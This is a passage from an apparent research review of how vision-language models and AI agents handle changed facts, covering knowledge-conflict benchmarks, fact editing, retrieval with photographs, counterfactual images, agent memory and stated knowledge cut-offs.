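Other studies also find partial transfer. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) taught models to recognise invented people from either pictures or descriptions, then tested them with both. Larger models learned more of the people, and varied training examples reduced overfitting, but neither improved the rate of transfer between pictures and descriptions. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) found the same asymmetry as Fu and colleagues in questions about everyday culture. Training on text questions helped with image questions more than the reverse. Training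 on image questions raised accuracy on text questions by only about four points on average.

Transfer is also weak in models that generate images. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026), models that learned facts about some subjects only by learning to draw them could use little of that knowledge in text-only answers. Training on examples that mix text and pictures of other subjects improved the results for all three models tested.

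### An experiment that would separate conflict from subject matter

To find out whether replacement itself does the damage, researchers could keep the update identical and vary only what the model learned beforehand:

1. Invent several thousand diplomats, with photographs of each, and train two copies of a vision-language model to recognise them all.
2. Teach the first copy a post for every diplomat. Teach the second copy something else about each of them, such as a birthplace, with the same amount of text.
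3. Train both copies on the same material, which gives every diplomat a post that differs from the one in step 2.
4. Compare the copies on older skills and unrelated facts at the point where each has learned the same share of the new posts.

In step 3, each fact replaces an old one in the first copy and is new to the second, while the subjects, photographs, wording and answers are identical. If the first copy loses more of its older abilities, the contradiction is the cause. If both lose the same amount, the gap in MMKU-Bench more likely comes from the benchmark's content. Training a third copy only on posts it has already learned would measure the damage from further training alone.

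Step 3 could follow the protocol for sound and text in *When the Same Musical Knowledge Forgets Differently* (2026). The protocol creates contradictions by replacing each correct answer with another drawn at random from the same category. It trains on these contradictions through both audio and text and records separate scores for each. A version for images could use photographs and typed names. Repeating the experiment with all the new posts in one region, and then with posts all over the world, would test Palit and colleagues' explanation.

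A short training run may store planted facts less firmly than years of web text store a real fact, such as the name of a prime minister. Researchers could vary the number of documents supporting each old fact to see whether firmly stored facts cause more errors when they change. They could also use real facts from *EvoWiki* (2024), a text-only benchmark that sorts facts into stable, changed and new according to each model's knowledge cut-off. They could add photographs and compare companies that changed their chief executive with companies founded after the cut-off, keeping the subject and the type of question the same.

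## Experiments on supplied evidence that contradicts stored knowledge

A system can update a model's answers without changing its weights by looking up the current fact when a user asks a question and putting it in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and search tools in commercial products use the same principle. The system's owner can correct, date or delete a stored passage in seconds, and the model forgets nothing because its weights don't change. But the old answer also stays in the weights, so the update works only if the model gives the answer supplied in the prompt instead.

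### From a photograph to a supplied passage

When a user shows a photograph and asks "What position does this person hold?", the question contains no name to search for. The system has to complete four steps:

1. It identifies the subject, either by naming the person or by finding similar images in its collection.
2. It retrieves passages about that subject.
3. The model finds the relevant statement in those passages.
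4. The model answers with that statement, even if its stored answer is different.

At the first step, the system may match the photograph to someone who looks similar, so the model can give another person's post even if it reads the passage perfectly. At the second step, the system may find the right person in an article that nobody has updated. At the third, irrelevant passages can distract the model. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) hid one useful passage among nine irrelevant ones. When the useful passage was in the middle, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers scored 6.6 points higher on word overlap with the reference answers if that passage was a picture of the text.

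Errors compound across the steps. If a system identifies 80% of subjects correctly, finds the right passage for 90% of those, and the model uses 67% of those passages correctly, only 48% of the final answers are right.

The first two of these rates are invented, but the third comes from MMKU-Bench. Fu and colleagues supplied the correct passage directly, with no search. InternVL2.5-8B then gave the new answer for 67% of replaced facts and 76% of new ones, far more than after any of their training methods. They attribute the lower score on replaced facts to conflict with stored answers. But the model gave the old answer in only 6.5% of outputs, so correcting all of those would still have left the score below 76%. The difference in subject matter may also explain some of the gap, as in the training results.

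### Supplied text against a stored fact

*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,573 conflicts, built by altering true descriptions of pictured subjects. Some altered descriptions give the subject the wrong name, such as "Eiffel Tower" for the Empire State Building. Others change a fact about the subject, such as Elon Musk's birth year, or change the meaning of a gesture. The researchers first recorded each model's answer without the altered description. They then supplied the description with another image of the subject and checked which answer the model gave.

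They conclude that multimodal models favour stored knowledge over supplied evidence. On average this held for all three models in their main comparison, with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. For facts about a subject, however, the open-ended results point the other way:

| Model | Wrong name: stored / supplied answer (%) | Changed fact: stored / supplied answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66 / 20 | 26 / 62 |
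| InternVL3-8B | 60 / 19 | 27 / 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 / 2 | 36 / 47 |

The first column is a poor guide to updating, because a model that can see the Empire State Building has good reason not to call it the Eiffel Tower. The second is closer to what happens when a minister changes office, and there all three models gave the supplied answer more often than the stored one. In multiple-choice questions, however, Qwen and InternVL gave the two answers almost equally often, and GPT-4o mini gave the stored answer more often. Listing the old answer as an option seems to make models more likely to give it, as it did in the tests of edited models.

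A model could follow the text without detecting the conflict. When asked whether a description contradicted its stored knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes for only 51% of the changed facts.

Whether the question names the subject or shows it in a picture can matter even more. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, collected 37,970 false statements about celebrities, buildings and artworks. They supplied each statement as text, then asked about its subject by name or with a picture. For each model, they kept only the subjects it recognised and the facts it could recall. The table shows how often each model gave its stored answer, first for questions that named the subject and then for questions that pictured it.

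| Model | Occupation | Artist of a work | Country of a building | Birth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 / 60.7 | 4.0 / 52.2 | 21.8 / 34.8 | 2.1 / 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.4 / 21.6 | 14.5 / 24.5 | 35.2 / 55.5 | 2.9 / 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 / 24.6 | 5.6 / 37.4 | 2.2 / 83.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.6 / 13.2 | 13.1 / 6.7 | 3.6 / 2.9 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.9 / 77.2 | 25.9 / 74.5 | 88.8 / 98.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

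A supplied correction can therefore work for a typed question about a person but fail for a photograph of the same person. Of the seven models tested, only Gemma-3-27B has small gaps throughout. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B still has the gap.

Paraselli and colleagues trace the difference to the feed-forward layers that look up stored facts. When the question named the subject, attention from the name to the supplied statement weakened that lookup. Blocking this attention made the model revert towards its stored answer, and restoring the original feed-forward outputs largely cancelled the effect. When the question showed the subject, blocking the same attention changed little. They attribute this to the model identifying a pictured subject too late to connect it with the statement before the lookup begins. Copying image representations from late layers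 into the first layer reduced stored answers to nearly the rate for named subjects.

This explanation is in some tension with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that simple classifiers could identify pictured objects from the first layers of Gemma and Qwen models. Both could be true if the early layers contain the subject's identity in a form that doesn't yet match its name in the supplied text.

Reasoning step by step did not reliably close the gap between the two kinds of question. It reduced Ministral-3-8B's stored answers by almost 30 points for both, which left the gap unchanged. It helped more to replace the subject's name in the supplied statement with "The entity pictured" and include the same picture as the question. The models then gave fewer stored answers about pictured subjects. The benefit was smaller when the statement came with a different picture of the same subject, which is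 what a user would usually supply.

The format of the evidence matters, as does the format of the question. Lee and colleagues gave 13 models a passage that contradicted their stored answer, either as text or as an image of the same text. They counted a model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer all three times. Based on their published figures for one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed about 53% of the image passages and 21% of the text passages. The rates were about 41% and 30% for GPT-5.4, and about 89% and 82% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An older LLaVA model followed text passages more often than image passages.

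When the researchers prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, its preference switched to typed text as well. The model's weights had not changed, so the preference depends partly on how the system processes the image. The change may simply have made the pictured text harder to read.

### An image against a stored expectation

Sometimes the image itself is the evidence that something has changed. If a company adds a fourth stripe to its three-striped logo, a model has to report four stripes even though it learned that there are three.

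In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on images that contradicted their stored knowledge, using pictures of 91 animals, each with an added leg. Five leading models of early 2025 counted the legs correctly an average of 2.1% of the time, although they made no errors on the unaltered images in a separate check. A simple classifier could read the leg count from vision encoders' outputs with 95% accuracy, so the failure probably arises after the image is encoded. Across all seven kinds of image in the benchmark, removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%.

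Newer models do better on a similar test but still fall well short of people. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Majority answers from groups of 25 people were correct for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on normal images and 47.5% on altered ones. The best model on altered images, Gemma-4-31B, scored 64.6%.

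On altered images, 77% of the errors were the expected number, so poor counting can't be the main cause. Models gave the expected number for about two-thirds of the images with a missing part, but only 22% to 36% of those with an extra one. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that recognising the picture triggers the stored answer.

Several changes made the models rely slightly more on the image. Warning them that some images were altered raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, as did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Letting four of the models reason at length added 3.8 points.

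Accuracy also varies by domain. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 counted correctly in 15.1% of altered images and gave the expected count in 84.5%, but it answered 85.1% of questions about altered industrial images correctly.

Images can also override stored knowledge when they shouldn't. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave five models images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object *usually* is. With normal images, the models answered at least 91.7% of these questions correctly. With recoloured ones, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models tended to name the colour shown.

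The next experiment used cases where a model answered both kinds of colour question correctly. Switching off 2.5% to 4.8% of its attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour but at most 7.5% of those about the visible colour. Recalling stored colours therefore depended on a small set of heads that the models mostly didn't need for identifying visible colours.

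In the counting experiments, models seem to do the reverse and default to stored knowledge, probably because a model can detect a colour easily but has to find and count each leg separately. A new photograph may therefore fail to correct an outdated count, while a photograph of a repainted building may interfere with the model's answer to a question about its former colour.

### Supplied text against an image

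The text and image in a prompt can also contradict each other. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models generally followed text over images, but recent experiments don't support a fixed preference for either.

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, tested whether models rely less on a source when it becomes harder to read. In one set of tests, they paired a picture of one arithmetic problem with the text of another. In a second set, they paired a chart with a written report that supported a different answer to the same question. They then blurred the image or corrupted the letters in the text, leaving the other source clean.

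They measured preference by comparing the probability of the text's answer $a_T$ with that of the image's answer $a_I$, adjusted for the number of tokens in each:

$$m=\frac{\log p(a_T)}{|a_T|}-\frac{\log p(a_I)}{|a_I|}$$

A positive $m$ favours the text. On arithmetic, five of the six open models shifted further when the researchers degraded the text than when they degraded the image. On charts, all six shifted further when they degraded the image. The contrast remained when plain pictures of tables replaced the charts. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the chart pattern in their written answers, which matters because $m$ does not always predict what a model writes. On arithmetic, its sign matched the written choice in only 75.4% of the cases where that choice was clear.

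The order of the sources can also affect the answer. Lee and colleagues gave models two false passages with different answers, one as text and one as an image. On one dataset, swapping their order changed which passage Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed in 60% of cases, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling models to consider both sources made Qwen's choices more balanced but GPT-5.4's less so.

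### Training a model to reason from supplied facts

If models use supplied facts unreliably, one remedy is to train them to use those facts. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) introduced CoT2Edit for text-only models. The model is trained once, and later updates only add facts to an external store. Unlike IKE, which relies on demonstrations in the prompt, CoT2Edit trains the procedure into the model's weights.

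A language model first wrote reasoning steps from a supplied fact to the answer to a question that depends on it, using 2,000 items from MQuAKE and about 1,000 longer passages. Its answers were checked against the correct ones. About 10,000 more examples came from facts about entities in another question-answering dataset. Supervised fine-tuning taught the format, and reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewarded correct answers and properly laid-out reasoning. After each round, the best new answers were added to the training data.

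A retriever finds the stored fact most similar to the user's question, and the model reasons from that fact. The reported accuracy on updates written as ordinary prose is 92%, about 20% better than IKE. With 20,000 to 30,000 stored facts, the method scored 89% on reworded questions and 93% on neighbouring questions that the updates should not affect.

These results suggest that practice at reasoning from updates carries over to new updates. They don't show that this approach would work with photographs, where the system must first identify the subject. Also, when two versions of a fact are stored, such as the invented diplomat Ilse Marrow's posts in Brazil and Kenya, retrieving only the closest fact leaves it largely to chance which version the model receives.

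Another risk is that this kind of training could make a model easier to mislead as well as easier to update. The language model that wrote the reasoning steps for the training data was prompted to "strictly follow" the supplied facts, and the reward includes no term for rejecting a false one.

### When the supplied evidence is false

Most conflict experiments use invented statements as evidence. When a model often follows these statements, that suggests it can be updated, but it also means the model accepts falsehoods. Researchers have to test both true and false evidence to distinguish a model's ability to update from its tendency to accept false claims.

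Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA on 2,620 examples. Most of these paired a question with a picture of a false passage and had the original, correct answer as the target. They then tested the model on another dataset, where the false passages contradicted its correct stored answers and the true passages contradicted its wrong ones.

| Pictured passage | Followed before training (%) | Followed after training (%) |
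|---|---|---|
| False | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| True | 80.4 | 83.9 |

The training reduced the model's acceptance of false passages without making it ignore true ones, but it still followed false passages almost as often as true ones. Preference training and a method that adjusts the model's internal states both made it follow false images less often, but their effect on its use of true images was not reported.

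This experiment leaves out facts that have changed. Its true passages correct the model's mistakes, and most of its training examples reward the model for keeping an answer that was right all along. After a minister leaves office, the model's stored answer is no longer right, and the passage that contradicts it is true. A model trained to keep its correct answers could reject this kind of update.

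*CC-VQA* (2026) makes the conflict explicit before the model gives its final answer. The model first writes out its own answer with supporting background knowledge, and the method then analyses that text and the retrieved passages in relation to the image. This can expose a passage about the wrong subject, but it is less useful when both texts describe the right person at different times, because the photograph may fit both.

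How far a model should follow a passage depends on how likely the fact is to have changed. Let $\pi$ be the probability that it has changed since the knowledge cut-off, $a$ the probability of finding a passage with the new answer if it has, and $b$ the probability of finding the same passage by error or deception if it hasn't. The probability that the passage is right is then

$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)b}$$

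With invented values of $a=0.9$ and $b=0.02$, a passage about a new minister is 95% likely to be right if $\pi=0.3$. A passage that gives a different birth year is only 4% likely to be right if $\pi=0.001$, a value that allows for an error in the old record. Paraselli and colleagues' models did nearly the opposite. They almost always accepted a false birth year, even though birth years can't change, and they kept their stored answers much more often for occupations, which can change.

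### Updating an agent's memory

An AI agent that works over weeks or months collects evidence such as conversations, screenshots and photographs. This memory can become outdated, just as a model's weights can. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 297 designs for such memories. Some designs only reuse stored records, some update them by fixed rules, and a few also change the rules with experience.

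New evidence can require three kinds of update. Suppose the memory records that Ilse Marrow is ambassador to Brazil:

- If the agent learns that she speaks Portuguese, it appends this fact and leaves the old record alone.
- If it learns that she started in May and not in March, it revises the record, which was wrong.
- If she moves to Kenya, it replaces Brazil as her current post but should keep the old record with an end date.

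To choose correctly, the agent must recognise when two records are versions of the same fact and know whether both can be true at once. For example, a diplomat can speak two languages but normally holds only one post.

The simplest rule is to treat the most recently saved record as current, but this fails when old evidence arrives late. If a colleague today uploads a photograph of Marrow at the Tokyo embassy, her earliest post, the agent will treat Tokyo as her current one. A safer rule is to compare the dates on which the facts were true and use the date of saving only when those are missing. If two sources disagree about the same period, the agent also needs to know where each record came from. Guo and colleagues include both the period of validity and the source among their principles for designing memories. They also recommend keeping memories linked to recoverable evidence, so that an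 agent can recheck a photograph when its written summary is in doubt.

*Latent Multimodal Memory Reasoning* (2026), which tests agents on long conversations with images, found that repeated retrieval can reinforce an outdated observation or lead an agent to confuse an intermediate state with the final one. An agent that retrieves five photographs of Marrow in Brazil and one in Kenya has more evidence for Brazil, but only the dates show that she has moved.

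## Observations of released models and of real changes in the world

Researchers can test released models on real changes to people, clubs and companies, rather than on invented facts, by comparing the models' answers with a dated record. But when a commercial model gives an outdated answer, they often can't tell why.

### Facts with a dated history

*MINED* contains 2,104 items about subjects that can be photographed and whose details change over time: countries, sport, companies, universities, organisations and competitions. Two annotators used Wikipedia to list each successive answer with its start and end dates, such as the clubs Lionel Messi has played for. They dropped a subject if 10 of the 15 models tested couldn't name it from its picture. This removes many recognition errors but not all, because a subject could stay if only six models recognised it.

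The benchmark's questions specify the time in different ways. Some ask which club the person in the picture "currently" plays for, some give a particular day, and some replace the date with an event, such as Jeff Bezos's time as chief executive of Amazon. An answer counts as right if it contains the correct value. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over four versions of each prompt that vary the wording or the picture.

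| Model | "Currently" | On a given date | During a named event |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.0 | 16.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.3 | 41.7 | 4.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 20.5 | 44.8 | 4.2 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 28.4 | 70.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.6 | 80.9 | 8.6 |
| Seed-1.6-Vision | 37.2 | 78.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3 | 85.0 | 18.7 |

Every model did much better when the question gave a date than when it said "currently". The two InternVL models came out together, and the larger one scored 25 points higher on dated questions but only 8 points higher on current ones. Size evidently helps more with recalling past facts than with giving current ones. Some of the gap is unavoidable because some of these facts changed after the models' cut-offs. But a model may also have stored the latest answer and still give an older one that appeared more often in its training data. Asking for the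 latest answer by date and then with "currently" would separate the two cases.

The researchers also sorted the answers to the "currently" questions. GPT-4.1 gave an outdated answer for 53.5% of items and an irrelevant one for 18.4%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B gave outdated answers for 27.5% and irrelevant ones for 57.6%. Stronger models therefore erred mostly by giving outdated answers, and the weakest by not knowing the subject's history at all. The exact shares are doubtful, though, because an item counted as up to date if any of its four answers was. The up-to-date share therefore can't be lower than the average score over the four answers, but for GPT-4.1 the share is 28.0% and the average is 37.6%.

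Models did best on the leaders of organisations, companies and countries, and worst on athletes and competition champions. The researchers suggest this is because public sources cover the leaders more widely. The rate of change probably matters too, since many competitions have a new champion every year, while a company can keep the same chief executive for ten years.

*MINED* also tests models on questions about the present when the prompt includes an accurate description of an earlier period. Qwen2-VL-7B gave the outdated answer 77.2% of the time with this text and 12.2% without it. GPT-4.1 did so 10.6% of the time with the text and 6.0% without it. A search system that returns an outdated article can therefore make a small model's answers worse.

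Some of the other scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 picked the earlier of two office-holders only 15.7% of the time, although guessing would give about 50%. The paper attributes such results to overthinking in larger models. Ambiguous wording is at least as likely a cause, because the question asks which was "the former", which can also mean the first one mentioned.

### Editing in the real answers

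*MINED* then tried to update LLaVA-1.5-7B with items the model had got wrong. When the weights were restored after every edit, fine-tuning the language part scored 97.2% on average, fine-tuning the vision part 86.6%, and IKE 76.0%. MEND and SERAC scored just over 60%.

When all the edits were applied before testing, fine-tuning the language part fell to 54.0% and SERAC to 51.2%. Fine-tuning's narrow lead came from three of the nine tasks, which reward a fixed way of answering. In two of them the model has to refuse because the date lies outside the recorded history, and in the third it answers yes or no. Fine-tuning scored 99% or 100% on all three. On the other six tasks, it averaged 31.1% and SERAC 47.9%. On "currently" questions, fine-tuning scored 31.0% and SERAC 53.7%.

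This agrees with the results on long series of invented edits, where separate storage held up better than repeated changes to the same weights. These tests score the edited items but not unrelated ones, so they don't show what else the fine-tuned model lost.

### News photographs and search

In *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind MMKU-Bench, study new facts rather than replaced ones. Their dataset, LiveVQA, has 107,143 questions about pictures from news articles, YouTube videos and academic papers published between April 2024 and May 2025. First-level questions ask what a picture shows, such as a place, person or event. Second-level questions ask for a detail that requires finding out more about the subject.

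The test set has 3,000 questions, half at each level. The table shows accuracy in percent for three models, with different kinds of search.

| Model and search | News, first level | News, second level | Papers, first level | Papers, second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 27.0 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1, text search | 25.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1, image and text search | 42.0 | 27.2 | 36.1 | 48.8 |
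| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 28.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text search | 17.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| o3, its own image search | 33.6 | 14.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |

Text search hardly helped GPT-4.1 and made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse. A model that can't tell what a photograph shows has little to put in a text query, whereas searching with the image itself can identify the subject. Even with image search, GPT-4.1 got nearly three-quarters of the detailed news questions wrong.

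The way Fu and colleagues chose the questions exaggerates the contrast. They kept only questions that a person could answer within ten minutes using a web browser and reverse image search, which favours systems that search. They also dropped questions that two of four models could answer without help. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among those four, which is part of the reason their scores without search are low.

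The same filter makes it hard to tell how much a later cut-off helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data extends to January 2025, seven months further than GPT-4.1's, yet the two score about the same on news. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which was also in the pool, scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter version, which was not in the pool. The paper suggests that this is because the two Qwen models had different training data, but the filter could also produce this result.

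GPT-4.1 named 6.3% of the people in the news pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro named 46.4%, although GPT-4.1 did better on places. Even with search, o3 named only 4.6% of people. OpenAI may have trained its models to avoid identifying people from photographs. If so, a model could fail a question about a pictured minister's post because it does not identify the minister, and updating the fact would not fix that.

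Models with similar knowledge also differ in how often they decline to answer instead of answering wrongly. Without search, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 14.2% of questions correctly, declined 64.2% and got 21.6% wrong. Gemma-3-27B answered 12.4% correctly, declined 24.0% and got 63.6% wrong, about three times Claude's share.

Fu and colleagues also used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-VL models on the new material. Training on multiple-choice questions with short answers worked better than training on plain questions or questions with reasoning. Models with larger LoRA additions learned more, by 5.4% on average. The test questions were reworded multiple-choice versions of training questions, so they were a fairly easy check of whether the model had learned the facts.

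Training on short answers and multiple-choice questions had the side effect of improving the score on MMMU's college-level questions by 4.2%. But accuracy on MMStar, another general test of vision-language models, fell from 65.8% to 58.2% after training on the simple answer format, and it declined whatever the format, the amount added or the length of training. The researchers interpret this as a conflict between learning new visual facts and preserving perception. They let the models answer MMStar in any format and had another model judge the answers, so a change in answer style is a less likely explanation than it was for MMEVOKE.

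### How makers keep products current

The models in these two studies date from 2023 to August 2025. For newer models, the makers' documents give the knowledge cut-off. Anthropic's specification pages for two models that take text and images, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, each list a cut-off for training data and another for reliable knowledge, and the two dates on each page are the same. Google publishes a cut-off for each Gemini model in its developer pages and model cards, which are short documents on a model's design, testing and limits.

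The gaps below start at the end of the cut-off month. For Gemini, the release column gives the date of the model card or developer page.

| Model | Release | Stated cut-off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | January 2025 | about 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | about 4 months |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | March 2026 | about 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months |
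| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | about 5 or 19 months |

Viktor Orbán left office a month before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model's training data ended in January, so its stored answer to who leads Hungary was already out of date at release. Claude Fable 5.1's data runs to June, but that adds only a few weeks of text from after the change, compared with many years of text in which Orbán is prime minister. The model could have learned the new answer but might not give it when asked.

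A newer model doesn't always have a later knowledge cut-off. Google's *Gemini models* gives January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, the same month that Fu and colleagues list for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic lists June 2026 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Models with different cut-offs are also in use at the same time. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists dates from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with a warning that the models may not know about later events.

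The card for the last model in the table, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), is unusually explicit about uneven updating. It says users can expect newer information in some domains, while in others the model's knowledge may end in January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* has the same warning, but the excerpt from the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card gives only one cutoff date, March 2026.

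Because 3.8 builds on 3.7, and the older limit matches the family's original cut-off, Google DeepMind probably trained an existing model further on newer material that covered only some subjects. If so, continued training at full commercial scale still left the model out of date on other subjects. A user who asks about two ministers may get one answer from 2026 and one from 2024, with no indication that the dates differ.

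The gap also grows after release. Anthropic commits to keeping Claude Fable 5 available until at least 9 June 2027, more than 16 months after its cut-off. Suppose the holders of some kind of post stay for five years on average and changes come at a steady rate. The share of stored answers that are out of date $t$ years after the cut-off is then

$$1-e^{-t/5}$$

This gives about 6% after 4 months and 23% after 16. For club players who move every two years on average, the figures would be 15% and 49%.

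Model makers use search to supply facts newer than a model's training data. Google lists support in *Gemini 3.6 Flash* for grounding answers in web search and Google Maps, and for reading web pages whose addresses a developer supplies.

These tools make a product hard to study from outside, because a right answer about a new minister may come from the weights, from a search, or from text that the maker adds to every prompt. A maker could also edit single facts in the weights, and users would see the same improvement. Developers who can control the tools can narrow down the source by asking the same question three times: with search off, with search on, and with search off but the correct article in the prompt. If only the third answer is right, the search failed. If all three are wrong, the model probably isn't using the evidence, or it has misread the photograph. If the first answer is right,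 it probably came from the weights, unless the maker's hidden instructions contain the fact.

### Systems that learn while in use

Some newer benchmarks test whether an AI agent improves as it works through a series of tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests models including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the whole history in the prompt until it no longer fits. Another gives the model a notepad to revise at every step. A third, Mem0, extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones. All three change what the model reads but not its weights, unlike Google's sleep framework. The researchers average five runs of each task, often with the items in a different order, because the effect of a lucky order could be mistaken for learning.

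*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, also from 2026, which uses controlled series of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to test memory and the ability to combine earlier lessons. The same paper describes FutureSim, in which agents forecast world events while news arrives in date order. FutureSim is closer to the problem of changing facts because later news can overturn what an agent noted earlier.

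To measure learning, researchers need to know how well the agent would have done without its experience. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in an environment, has 100 advanced tasks. Agents try them either with no preparation or after completing two related basic tasks for each. If $s_t$ is the score on task $t$ with experience and $s_t^0$ the score without it, the average gain over $T$ tasks is

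$$G=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t-s_t^0)$$

An average like this can hide an agent's failure to drop an outdated belief. In an invented series of 20 database tasks, someone renames a key column after the fifteenth. Without memory, the agent scores 0.6 throughout. With memory, it scores 0.9 on the first 15 tasks but 0.3 on the last five, because it keeps using the old name. Its average gain is still 0.15, even though memory now lowers its score. Reporting the gain separately before and after the change would reveal this, as would counting the tasks the agent needs to recover.

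Memory can do harm even when nothing in it is out of date. In a study of code repair, Cheng, Du and colleagues found that lessons from one family of tasks could hurt performance on others.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) compares three agents over 27 series of tasks. The agent that stored lessons by task family scored 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, and 0.063 higher than one that used a single memory for everything. The single memory was therefore slightly worse than no updates. This resembles a model edit that also changes answers it was not meant to change, except that the agent's owner can find and delete the lesson responsible.

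Gains are also hard to attribute to memory alone. *SCLATE* (2026) tests ten models in three agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, using either the program's own memory or an outside system such as Mem0. The models differed widely in how they used the same program and memory, so a memory system that keeps one agent up to date may not help another much.

These benchmarks are of little help with photographs. *Continual Learning Bench* covers software engineering, signal processing, epidemic forecasting, database queries, strategy games and demand forecasting, and AgentCL's three fields don't centre on images either. A visual version could show an agent dated photographs and news reports over several simulated months, during which some people change jobs. It could then show the agent a new photograph and ask who holds each job now and who held it before.
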